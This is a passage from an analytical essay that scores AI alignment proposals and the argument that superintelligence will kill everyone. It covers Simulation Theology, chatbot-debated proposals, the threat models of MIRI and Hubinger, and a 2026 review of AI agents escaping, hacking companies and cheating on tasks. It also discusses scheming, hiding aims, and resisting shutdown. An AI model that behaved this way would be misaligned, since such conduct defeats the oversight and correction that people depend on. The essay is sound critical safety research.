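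In the theology, a creator runs our universe to prepare human minds for work outside it, much as engineers train robots in simulations before giving them bodies. Each human life supplies training data. The AI can't leave the simulation and exists only while the simulation runs. If the AI killed people, enslaved them or kept them endlessly entertained, the data would lose its value and the creator might shut the simulation down. A selfish AI that believed this would have a reason to protect people even when nobody on Earth was watching.

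Habdank models this on religious belief. The first version states that people with psychopathic traits behave far better if they believe a god is watching and will punish them. It cites a 2007 experiment whose title describes reminding people of God before an anonymous economic game, which is poor support for a claim about psychopaths.

The AI wouldn't have to be sure of the theology to be deterred. Habdank writes that deterrence works if pqL > G. Here p is how likely the AI thinks the theology is to be true, q is the chance that harming people would lead to shutdown, L is what the AI would lose, and G is what it would gain from the harm. If p is 1 percent, q is 10 percent and L is 10,000, then pqL is 10, so the AI would give up any gain smaller than 10.

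But the AI can imagine other creators. One might be running the simulation to find an AI bold enough to replace humanity, and might shut it down if none appears. If the AI assigns this story the same three numbers, the expected loss from restraint is also 10, and the two threats cancel out. Philosophers have long made a similar objection to Pascal's argument for believing in God. The comparison with robots may favor the rival story, since the minds that engineers train in simulations are AI systems. Habdank rules out the rival story with a theological stipulation that only human minds suit the creator's purpose.

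The proposal also relies on the AI wanting to continue existing. That desire gives the AI a reason to fear the creator, but also a reason to resist being shut down. Habdank recognizes this risk and makes acceptance of shutdown one of the main things to measure.

Habdank would avoid deceiving the AI by telling it that people constructed the worldview and that nobody knows whether its premise is true. This is better than lying, but a superintelligence would then know that its makers constructed the worldview to protect themselves, and could reasonably discount it.

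### A good test of an unlikely idea

The first version's test plan was thin. It proposed looking for references to the creator in a model's reasoning, but a model can learn a vocabulary without adopting the beliefs. In the revision, Habdank treats such references as evidence only that the model learned the material, and proposes comparing nine versions of the same model. One gets no further training, one is trained on the full theology, and the other seven are meant to rule out simpler explanations.

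| What the model learns instead | What a tie with the full theology would suggest |
|---|---|
| Ordinary safety material | Any further safety training works |
| Someone sees everything, but there are no consequences | Belief in being watched is enough |
| A threat of shutdown or punishment, but no all-seeing observer | Fear is enough |
| The AI's survival depends on human welfare, with no simulation | A shared interest is enough |
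| Human flourishing matters | A plain statement of values is enough |
| An equally elaborate story with no bearing on alignment | Any grand story works |
| The theology's rules of behavior without the story | The rules are enough |

All the trained versions get the same amount and kind of training. Each then faces matched situations that differ only in whether the model has reason to think someone is observing it. The difference in behavior is the compliance gap. Habdank also requires low rates of deception and harm, because a model that deceives people 40 percent of the time in both conditions has a gap of zero.

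The people who write the test scenarios must not see the training material, which may contain arguments against the theology along with the right replies. Researchers would register their predictions and methods beforehand. AI judges from several model families would grade the answers without being told which version produced them. Habdank also predicts that the theology's advantage will grow with model size, and accepts that the case for the theology weakens if the advantage shrinks.

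Few proposals from well-known researchers have come with a test plan this thorough. Still, Habdank reports no results, even though the first stage requires no training, only putting each text into an existing model's instructions. The plan also gives Habdank two ways to keep the idea after a failed test. If the full theology fails to beat its rivals, its structure "should be reevaluated", a mild penalty. Habdank also warns that a test on models that are too small could discredit the idea prematurely. That could be true, but this auxiliary assumption could excuse any failure unless Habdank names the smallest suitable model beforehand.

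Someone can think this is a good test and still expect the theology to fail it. To pass, an elaborate story has to beat a plain list of the behavior it recommends and six other alternatives, and there is no strong reason to expect that it will. Passing would also show only that the story influences present models, which may be much worse than a superintelligence at finding flaws in it.

### Asking chatbots for a verdict

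Viral Collaborative Wisdom (VCW), proposed by Gray Cox of the College of the Atlantic, treats alignment as a relationship between people and AI systems instead of a control problem. It draws on peace studies, including work on negotiation that separates what people demand from why they want it. People and AI systems would discover shared values through continuing dialogue. *Dialogical Reasoning Across AI Architectures* (Cox, 2026) tested VCW by having AI models discuss it.

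Three models, Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o, took turns defending and criticizing VCW, which gave six pairings. Each pair exchanged 12 messages after reading an introduction of almost 5,000 words. Critics had instructions to look for fundamental flaws and not to "sacrifice intellectual honesty for the appearance of consensus". Claude assessed every exchange, wrote the software, analyzed the results and drafted parts of the paper.

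The critics found serious problems. Claude asked how anyone could tell an AI that had developed good values through dialogue from one that had learned to imitate doing so. In another discussion, Claude concluded that VCW was "significantly oversold" and faced insurmountable problems as a complete plan, partly because some AI systems would be far more capable than people. Gemini, by contrast, concluded in one discussion that VCW was a significant advance.

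Cox says that the experiment doesn't validate VCW, but later writes that the method "provides evidence for the framework it tests". It is hard to see what evidence could have counted the other way:

- When a critic moved closer to VCW, Cox counted it as the mutual transformation that dialogue is supposed to produce.
- When a critic went on disagreeing, Cox counted it as productive tension, which good dialogue also allows.
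- In early trials, the models got VCW's name wrong in 90 of 93 cases, usually replacing "Collaborative" with "Cooperative". Cox took this as an illustration of VCW's claim that people have to work to maintain shared meanings.

This is the pattern that bothered Popper about Adler. The experiment could have failed in another sense if the models had given shallow or repetitive answers, but that would have counted against using chatbots as critics, not against VCW.

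Even the results about chatbots are weaker than they look. Cox cites a 42 percent increase in message length as evidence that the discussions deepened, but the instructions for those rounds called for more detail. Cox also finds that different models raise different objections. According to the paper's summary, Gemini raised objections about scale and GPT-4o about bias, but the quotations in the results show the reverse. Cox ran no discussions between two copies of the same model, so the differences could be due to chance.

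A control could have made the exercise informative. Cox could have written an equally long and learned introduction to a plan known to be useless, such as using horoscopes to make models truthful, and run the same discussions. If the models had praised both plans, their praise would not have been evidence for VCW. Cox could also have hidden a known flaw in a sound plan and counted how many critics found it. To test VCW itself, researchers could have AI systems mediate disputes, some using VCW's methods and others ordinary ones, and predict beforehand which disputes would end in lasting agreements.

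The discussions took little effort and produced a useful list of objections. Cox calls telling real from imitated dialogue a priority for future work, which is a sensible response to criticism. Objections from a chatbot are a reason to revise a proposal, but they can't replace testing it.

### The "fractal" exchange

On LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers post, a writer who proposed a "fractal" approach to AI safety argued with a reader about what counts as a proper proposal. The reader wanted something testable, such as pseudocode (an informal outline of a program), and had asked Claude to pick out the parts of the writer's argument that were testable and mechanistic.

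The author answered with a long assessment by ChatGPT. According to the assessment, nobody can fit a full proof into a forum comment, the reader had shown no sign of looking at the papers and prototypes the author had mentioned, and such demands amount to gatekeeping. The author's underlying worry was that a community that dismisses everything that isn't "specific and mathematical" may never examine the ideas it needs.

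Some of this is fair. Many good ideas don't fit into a comment, and people should read a paper before concluding that it contains no mechanism. But the reader had asked only for a mechanism or an outline of one, which is far less than a full proof. Self-other overlap fits into one sentence: reducing the difference between a model's internal activity on prompts about itself and on prompts about Bob will make the model deceive Bob less often. Simulation Theology, which is far stranger, also describes a result that would count against it. An author with a definite idea can usually give one step that someone else could carry out and one result to expect, and leave the details to the papers.

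ChatGPT also argued that strict standards will exclude more and more good ideas, because communities can add reviewers only gradually while the number of possible solutions and failures grows much faster. The premise is plausible, but it supports strict standards, because scarce reviewers need a quick way to decide what to read. Asking for one testable claim is among the quickest, and reading several papers to find out whether there is one takes far longer.

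Neither chatbot was an independent judge, because the reader had told Claude to look for testable content and the author had asked ChatGPT whether the arguments were logical and consistent. A proposal can be consistent without making any claim about the world, so a favorable answer from ChatGPT could not have satisfied the reader.

### Why polish tells readers less than it did

Chatbots helped write all three of the most recent texts. Habdank lists eight models that helped with the revised paper, in tasks from drafting to checking references, and Cox describes Claude's contribution in detail. Both are right to disclose this. Readers can infer less from good prose, neat tables and a long list of references when a chatbot may have produced them, though using one doesn't make an idea wrong.

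A polished paper used to take weeks of work, which few people would put into an idea they hadn't thought through. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 proposals are serious, and that 90 percent of the serious ones and 10 percent of the rest are polished. A reader who opens only polished proposals sees 45 serious ones and 95 others, so about one in three is serious. If chatbots raise the polished share of the rest to 85 percent, the same reader sees 45 serious ones and about 808 others. Only about one in 19 is then serious, hardly better than the one in 20 the reader would get by choosing at random.

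References can also look sound when they are wrong. The first version of Habdank's paper credits a survey of the problems with training on human feedback to Irving, Christiano and Amodei. The revision gives the right authors, Casper and colleagues, and corrects the garbled title of another paper. Habdank says all the references in the revision have been checked. Chatbots often make such mistakes, though people make them too.

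In March 2025, LessWrong's moderators responded to the large number of such texts by telling users that pasting in an essay written by a language model would not usually meet the forum's standards. They told people who wrote with AI help to spend at least a minute on every 50 words and to leave out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand. At that rate, a 5,000-word proposal would take at least an hour and 40 minutes.

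A post on the forum later that year warned people who thought they had made a scientific breakthrough with a chatbot that they probably hadn't. It advised them to show the idea to a model in a fresh conversation and ask for a careful critical analysis. This is good advice because a chatbot that has spent weeks developing an idea with someone tends to agree with it. But it is only a first filter, because a fresh model can miss a flaw or invent one, and an author who keeps asking until some model approves learns very little from the approval.

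### Getting a hearing without credentials

Experts may also make the opposite mistake and miss good ideas because, like the cryptographers Schneier describes, they mostly read people they have heard of. Chatbots make this worse, because readers who can no longer judge a proposal by its polish may rely more on the author's name. That would be a mistake, since Habdank's little-known proposal has a thorough test plan and Hinton's famous suggestion about maternal instincts came with none.

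Asking for a testable claim is fairer than asking for credentials, because an outsider can meet the request without anyone's permission. But someone with a sound theoretical idea may not be able to program, or may not know the field's vocabulary well enough to make the idea seem definite. A rule for rejecting untestable proposals isn't enough in these cases, because such people also need somebody to help them state the idea.

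ARC's contest in 2022 offered some of that help. The Alignment Journal is a more permanent route. It accepts papers on the scientific foundations of understanding, predicting and steering AI, and authors can submit a preprint at any time and in any format. The journal pays its reviewers, with a bonus for finishing early, and publishes a summary of the reviews with every paper, so readers can see what experts thought was wrong with it. Hadfield-Menell is one of the senior editors, and Christiano and Irving are on the advisory board.

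Paying reviewers addresses the shortage raised in ChatGPT's argument about numbers, but may not end it. The journal's public list recently showed four papers under review, which together needed nine reviewers and had three. The promise of a summary also seems to cover only papers the journal publishes, so a rejected outsider might still have no public explanation to respond to.

None of these routes suits every text. Self-other overlap is probably within the journal's scope, but a worldview without results, like Simulation Theology, fits less well. Its author could first run the prompt-only stage of the test and submit the results, whether or not they were favorable.

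### Scores

An arrow shows a change between the proposal as first stated and as it stands in late 2026.

| Question | Self-other overlap | Simulation Theology | Viral Collaborative Wisdom | "Fractal" safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism specificity | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Key step | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Testable predictions | 1 | 1 → 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial evaluation | 0 → 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Transfer argument | 1 | 0 → 1 | 0 | 0 |

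Carauleanu and colleagues give the prompts, layers and settings for self-other overlap, so others could repeat the training. The method only partly addresses the key step, which is to make an AI care about what other people want without confusing their wants with its own. The experiment could have shown no fall in deception, but the fall it did show would also be expected if the models had merely learned to name the room with the expensive item. Critics have challenged the idea publicly but informally. The argument that the method will transfer to larger models is that pressure to perform well will keep them from deceiving themselves or treating the training prompts as a special case, but nobody has measured whether it does.

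A stranger could set up Habdank's comparison but would have to write most of the training texts. The key step is to give an AI a reason to behave well when unobserved, one it will still accept once it is much more capable than people. The theology offers a reason, but the rival-creator objection defeats it. The revised plan scores a 2 because it predicts that the full theology will beat both the placebo story and the plain rules, a result a skeptic wouldn't expect. Habdank lists many possible failures and answers each one, but outsiders haven't yet tried to break the proposal.

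VCW has a procedure for dialogue, but someone else would have to guess how to build an AI around it. Its key step is distinguishing an AI that shares people's values from one that only talks as if it does, but Cox leaves that step for later. The critics in the experiment were chatbots, one of which had helped write the paper, so the discussions don't count as adversarial evaluation.

The scores for "fractal" safety are based only on what the author offered in the exchange. If the papers contain a procedure and a prediction, the author could raise two of the zero scores by quoting them.

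## The argument that no current proposal will work

None of the proposals so far fully resolves its key step, which is a good reason to keep working and to rely on none of them yet. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go much further, arguing that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. People often reject alignment proposals on these grounds, so we should ask the same questions about this argument as about the proposals.

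### The five premises

The book relies heavily on parables, and about a third of it is a story about a fictional AI called Sable. MIRI's *The Problem* makes much the same case more directly. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose president is Soares. The argument has five main premises:

1. AI won't stop at human level. In about a year, Go programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest.
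2. A superintelligence will pursue goals persistently. Finishing a long task in a surprising world means working around obstacles, and people who try to correct the AI or switch it off are obstacles too.
3. Its goals won't be the ones its developers intended. Developers adjust a network until it behaves well, without knowing what it has come to want. Evolution similarly selected people for having descendants, and produced people who like junk food.
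4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and no interference.
5. Developers get only one try. They can test their methods on AI that is too weak to take over, but the methods then have to work the first time on AI that could.

MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent if governments don't intervene. If extinction required all five premises, each would have to be about 98 percent likely given the ones before it, since 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90. At 90 percent each, the chance of all five being true would be 59 percent. This calculation is slightly unfair to MIRI, because extinction could still happen in some other way if one premise were false. But it shows how little doubt such a high estimate allows.

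### The charge that nothing could refute it

In November 2025, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu posted a reply to the book on their company's website. The company, Mechanize, sells environments for training AI systems and would lose business if governments stopped AI development. This is a reason to check their claims carefully, but it doesn't make them wrong.

They say that a theory about how training shapes an AI's goals should also predict something about present AI, and that a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligence is "functionally unfalsifiable". They don't ask to see a hostile superintelligence as evidence.

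Yudkowsky and Soares do cite present models. Their online appendix lists six kinds of misbehavior, including blackmail by one Claude model, cheating on coding tasks by another, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They say this is what we should expect if AI systems have "alien drives". Mechanize answers that the list looks more human than alien, since people also blackmail, cheat and admire Hitler. The list fits both readings, so it can't be used to choose between them. A better test would be to agree beforehand on what would count as misbehavior unlike that of any person or fictional character in the training data, and then look for it.

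Yudkowsky and Soares also say that a chatbot's friendliness is little evidence about its goals, because developers kept training it until it sounded friendly. Mechanize compares this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies wants to poison the office. The comparison is weak, because nobody kept training the coworker until they acted friendly. Still, a chatbot's friendliness is not evidence that it has bad goals, so the third premise needs other support.

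The argument's main support is a comparison with evolution. Mechanize objects that evolution can change only genes, which don't store what a person learns during life, whereas training adjusts every connection in a network. It prefers a comparison with upbringing, in which a child raised where everyone thinks it is wrong to lend money at interest will usually think so too. MIRI accepts that training is much less random than evolution, but says that both find simple solutions first and then build on them. Instead of choosing between the analogies, researchers can train models toward one goal and observe what they pursue in unfamiliar situations.

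*The problem* (2025), the version of MIRI's text on the forum LessWrong, adds that most possible goals would be very bad for people. *Counting arguments and AI* criticizes this kind of reasoning because the result depends on how training selects a goal, not on how many bad goals exist. Its example is a phone's autocorrect, which has far too many options to check them all but still does much better than chance.

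### Dangers that don't appear early

Defenders reply that some dangers have no early precedent. MIRI says you can't learn whether someone would abuse power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. In the LessWrong discussion of *The problem*, one defender imagines a city raising a dragon. Whatever the city learns from the baby dragon has to work the first time on an adult that could burn it down, even if the dragon takes ten years to grow up.

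Mechanize expects AI to go through a long stage in which it can resist people somewhat but can't defeat them. Microsoft is in that position now, since nobody could easily shut it down but it can't take over the world. People could find and fix problems with AI during this stage.

A critic in the LessWrong discussion objected that conditions always differ somewhat between a test and real use, yet a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The critic said defenders of the argument therefore had to name a change that would make the safety method fail. The critic accepted that an AI working against people might behave well until it could win. But that AI would already be scheming, and the critic saw no reason why methods for preventing scheming should stop working just when AI became able to take over.

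The defender answered by supposing that two dozen things change between the two situations. Researchers notice early signs of twelve and foresee another six, which leaves six that nobody has prepared for. If each of these has an 80 percent chance of being harmless, the chance that all six are harmless is 0.8⁶, or about 26 percent. If each has a 99 percent chance, the chance for all six is about 94 percent, and the dragon story gives no evidence about which estimate is closer to the truth.

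Each new generation of models could provide evidence about this disagreement. Before it arrived, both sides would write down which safety methods they expected to keep working on it, and afterward they would count the failures. Yudkowsky and Soares should become less confident if methods kept working for several generations, including on models with new abilities, and Mechanize should become less confident if every generation brought failures that nobody had predicted.

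### Checking the premises

People can also check an argument's premises without waiting to see whether its conclusion comes true. In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Kaveh (2026) accepts that superintelligence is possible but disputes the fourth premise. Kaveh complains that extinction scenarios often explain at length how an AI could get the wrong goals, then cover the killing in two or three vague paragraphs. Moving enough material to build a machine civilization takes a long time, and people might notice the preparations for a worldwide attack.

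Pessimists often answer that you can be sure a top chess program will beat you without predicting its moves. Kaveh replies that the physical world isn't a chessboard. Our confidence in the chess program also comes from the many games it has won, but nobody has seen a contest between people and a superintelligence. Kaveh's objection applies mainly to extinction happening soon, because an AI could wait until people had built the factories and robots it needed.

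### The record of predictions

Defenders of this argument say that pessimists have made predictions about present AI and that some came true. A correct prediction favors the pessimists only over people who expected something different. Pessimists did better than people who expected AI to remain a passive tool, but they have made few predictions that would distinguish them from someone who expects powerful AI agents that people can control.

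The most relevant new evidence comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), which reviews the year since the original book came out. It reports that AI agents at OpenAI began breaking loose in May, soon reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. Groups of agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access.

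This supports the second premise and should worry anyone who thought developers had such behavior under control. It supports the third less strongly, because an agent may cheat just to get a high score, which is a familiar failure and not an alien goal. Mechanize could point out that people discovered the problem and survived, though by the review's account, OpenAI didn't disclose it until the end of July, and outsiders learned in August that it was worse than the company had first implied.

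Other predictions have done badly. In *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, Shariatmadari (2025) recalls that Yudkowsky once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Mechanize says that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee today's language models or how easy it would be to make such capable models behave in a friendly way.

*Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Soares has since put a time limit on a forecast: he thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left. His decision to stop saving for retirement doesn't show that the forecast is correct, though it does show that he believes it.

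| Date | Prediction | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | Nanotechnology will destroy humanity by 2010 (Yudkowsky) | Wrong |
| 2025 | AI will appear more goal-directed as it gets better at long tasks (MIRI) | Supported by the 2026 incidents, but many others expected it |
| 2025 | AI will get better at deception as it becomes more capable (MIRI) | Partly supported, since models have become better at recognizing tests |
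| 2025 | Superintelligence built with present methods will kill everyone (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Untested |
| October 2026 | Humanity probably has less than ten years left (Soares) | Open until October 2036 |

Even a forecast with a short deadline may teach us little. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who gives about a 20 percent chance that misaligned AI will end normal life within a year. Suppose we start with even odds between that forecast and one of 1 percent. After a year without disaster, the chance that the pessimistic forecast was the better one is

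0.80 / (0.80 + 0.99) ≈ 45 percent.

### What unfalsifiability says about truth

A claim that nobody can test may still be true. For example, an asteroid that no telescope can detect could be on its way to Earth. If Mechanize is right that the book's theory is unfalsifiable, that doesn't make superintelligence safe. An untested claim that it is safe would be no better supported than the book's theory.

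But unfalsifiability limits how confident anyone should be. An observation should make pessimists more confident only if a different observation would have made them less confident. Someone who became more worried because of the 2026 incidents should have become at least slightly less worried if the year had passed without any. If pessimists say that recent evidence hardly matters either way, their 90 percent estimate has to rest almost entirely on the premises, and the third and fifth are still disputed.

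Governments can still take precautions with much less confidence than that, as they do against wars that may never come.

### The claim that alignment is basically solved

The opposite view is open to the same charge. Liron Shapira's *AI Alignment Is Solved?!* is the transcript of an October 2023 debate with Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University. Pope said that alignment had probably been "basically solved" by training models on human ratings and having them imitate human examples. He compared alignment to car suspension. A 1960s suspension would do badly on a modern performance car, but engineers already knew how to go about building better ones.

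Shapira asked what would happen when an AI designed a string of DNA and people had to approve or reject it without understanding it. Pope answered that an AI becomes skilled only where it has data that distinguish good results from bad ones, and that people can at least partly understand those data. This only partly addresses the key step. For example, an AI can learn to write working code from a set of tests even if the tests don't show whether the code has a hidden flaw.

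Pope also expected that by 2028 AI would be fast and cheap and would resemble the best programmer in every language at once. He didn't expect it to be able to copy a strawberry cell by cell. The programming forecast has held up well so far, but it is about what AI can do, not whether people can control it.

Pope expected current methods to control a superintelligence well enough to avoid "complete extermination of the human race". Agents that escape and hack companies don't contradict this, so he could count almost any outcome short of extinction as a success. He admitted that alignment might be very hard. He should change his mind if a model became highly skilled in a field where people couldn't tell its good work from its bad work, or if a safety method failed abruptly as models improved, despite attempts to repair it.

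### The middle position

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, thinks current models are fairly well aligned but the hard part of alignment is still ahead. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), he says people can still check what models do by reading records of their work. The misaligned models so far have also been easy to catch, often because they wrote down their bad intentions. Neither will necessarily be true of more capable models.

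Hubinger had set out three ways that training could go wrong in early 2024, with the chance that each would be catastrophic:

| Cause of misalignment | Estimate in early 2024 | View in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text is enough to give a large model its own aims | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Further training brings out a misaligned character that the model learned to imitate | 10–15% | Seen so far only in forms that are easy to detect |
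| Training on long real-world tasks rewards seeking power, and the model hides its aims to protect them | 20–25% | Not yet really encountered, and still the most worrying |

He lowered the first estimate because models trained to predict text had remained predictors as they grew, as he and his coauthors had argued in 2023. He was right to revise it in response to evidence, but if we take the middle of each range and treat the causes as independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls only from 37 to 34 percent.

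Hubinger's third cause is the one to test. Researchers could train otherwise identical models for different amounts of time on long tasks, such as running a business for profit, and check whether the models trained longer hide their aims more often. Hubinger wants to study this with deliberately misaligned models. If training on long tasks repeatedly failed to produce hidden aims, even in models capable of hiding them, he should lower his largest estimate. If it produced hidden aims that no known method could remove, he should move closer to Yudkowsky and Soares's view. The 2026 incidents involved seeking resources, but they support his third cause only if training on long tasks caused this behavior.

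### What a critic owes

A critic can reject any alignment proposal by saying a superintelligence would find a way around it. If the proposal passes a test, the critic can say the model tested wasn't smart enough to get around it. This objection is as unfalsifiable as the claim that a sufficiently intelligent AI will come to care about people, and it doesn't identify a flaw that researchers could fix.

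Criticism is more useful when it describes how a proposal would fail. Carey showed how a single sign error could make a robot ignore its off switch, and Barnes showed how a debater could hide a flaw that neither side could find. Researchers could try to fix both problems, and debate's supporters did try to fix the one Barnes found. Yudkowsky's question about judges who share mistakes also points to a specific failure, and it is a more useful criticism of debate than his general argument that everyone will die.

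A critic who says only that nobody has shown a plan to work doesn't need to explain how it would fail, because the proposer has to supply the evidence that it works. But a critic who says the plan can't work is making a claim about the world, and should say what would go wrong, at which step, and what we would see if the claim were mistaken. The five premises give a general reason to expect failure, but a critic who uses them against a particular proposal still has to show where that proposal leaves the problem unsolved.

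### Scores

These are views about whether methods will work, not methods themselves, so mechanism specificity measures how clearly each view explains why alignment would succeed or fail. An arrow shows a change between when the view was first stated and late 2026.

| Question | Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Pope, 2023 | Hubinger, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism specificity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Key step | 1 | 1 | 1 |
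| Testable predictions | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Adversarial evaluation | 0 → 1 | 1 | 0 → 1 |
| Transfer argument | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each view describes a mechanism but leaves out when it would take effect. Hubinger's view comes closest to scoring a 2, but he doesn't say how much training on long tasks would be dangerous.

Yudkowsky and Soares mainly need to show that lessons from weaker AI won't carry over to stronger AI. The possibility that AI will scheme is a real reason to expect this, but they haven't shown that developers will fail to prevent scheming while AI is still weak. Pope needs to show that people can keep giving good feedback to AI that surpasses them, and his answer about data covers only part of the problem. Hubinger needs to show that long tasks will produce hidden aims that people can't detect or remove. His argument is plausible, but he hasn't demonstrated this yet.

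Hubinger gets a 2 for predictions because in 2023 he predicted a result that would have surprised anyone who expected large models to become misaligned through text prediction alone. Proponents of the other two views made predictions that could prove false, but their opponents often expected the same results. Critics have challenged all three views in public, though without agreed rules.

All three also name something that has to stay true or change as AI improves. Pope's view depends on safety methods keeping pace with what AI can do, and Hubinger's depends on misalignment becoming harder to see. Yudkowsky and Soares expect methods that work on weak AI to fail on AI that can take over. Counting failures in each new generation of models would provide some evidence on all three, but only from AI that people can still control.
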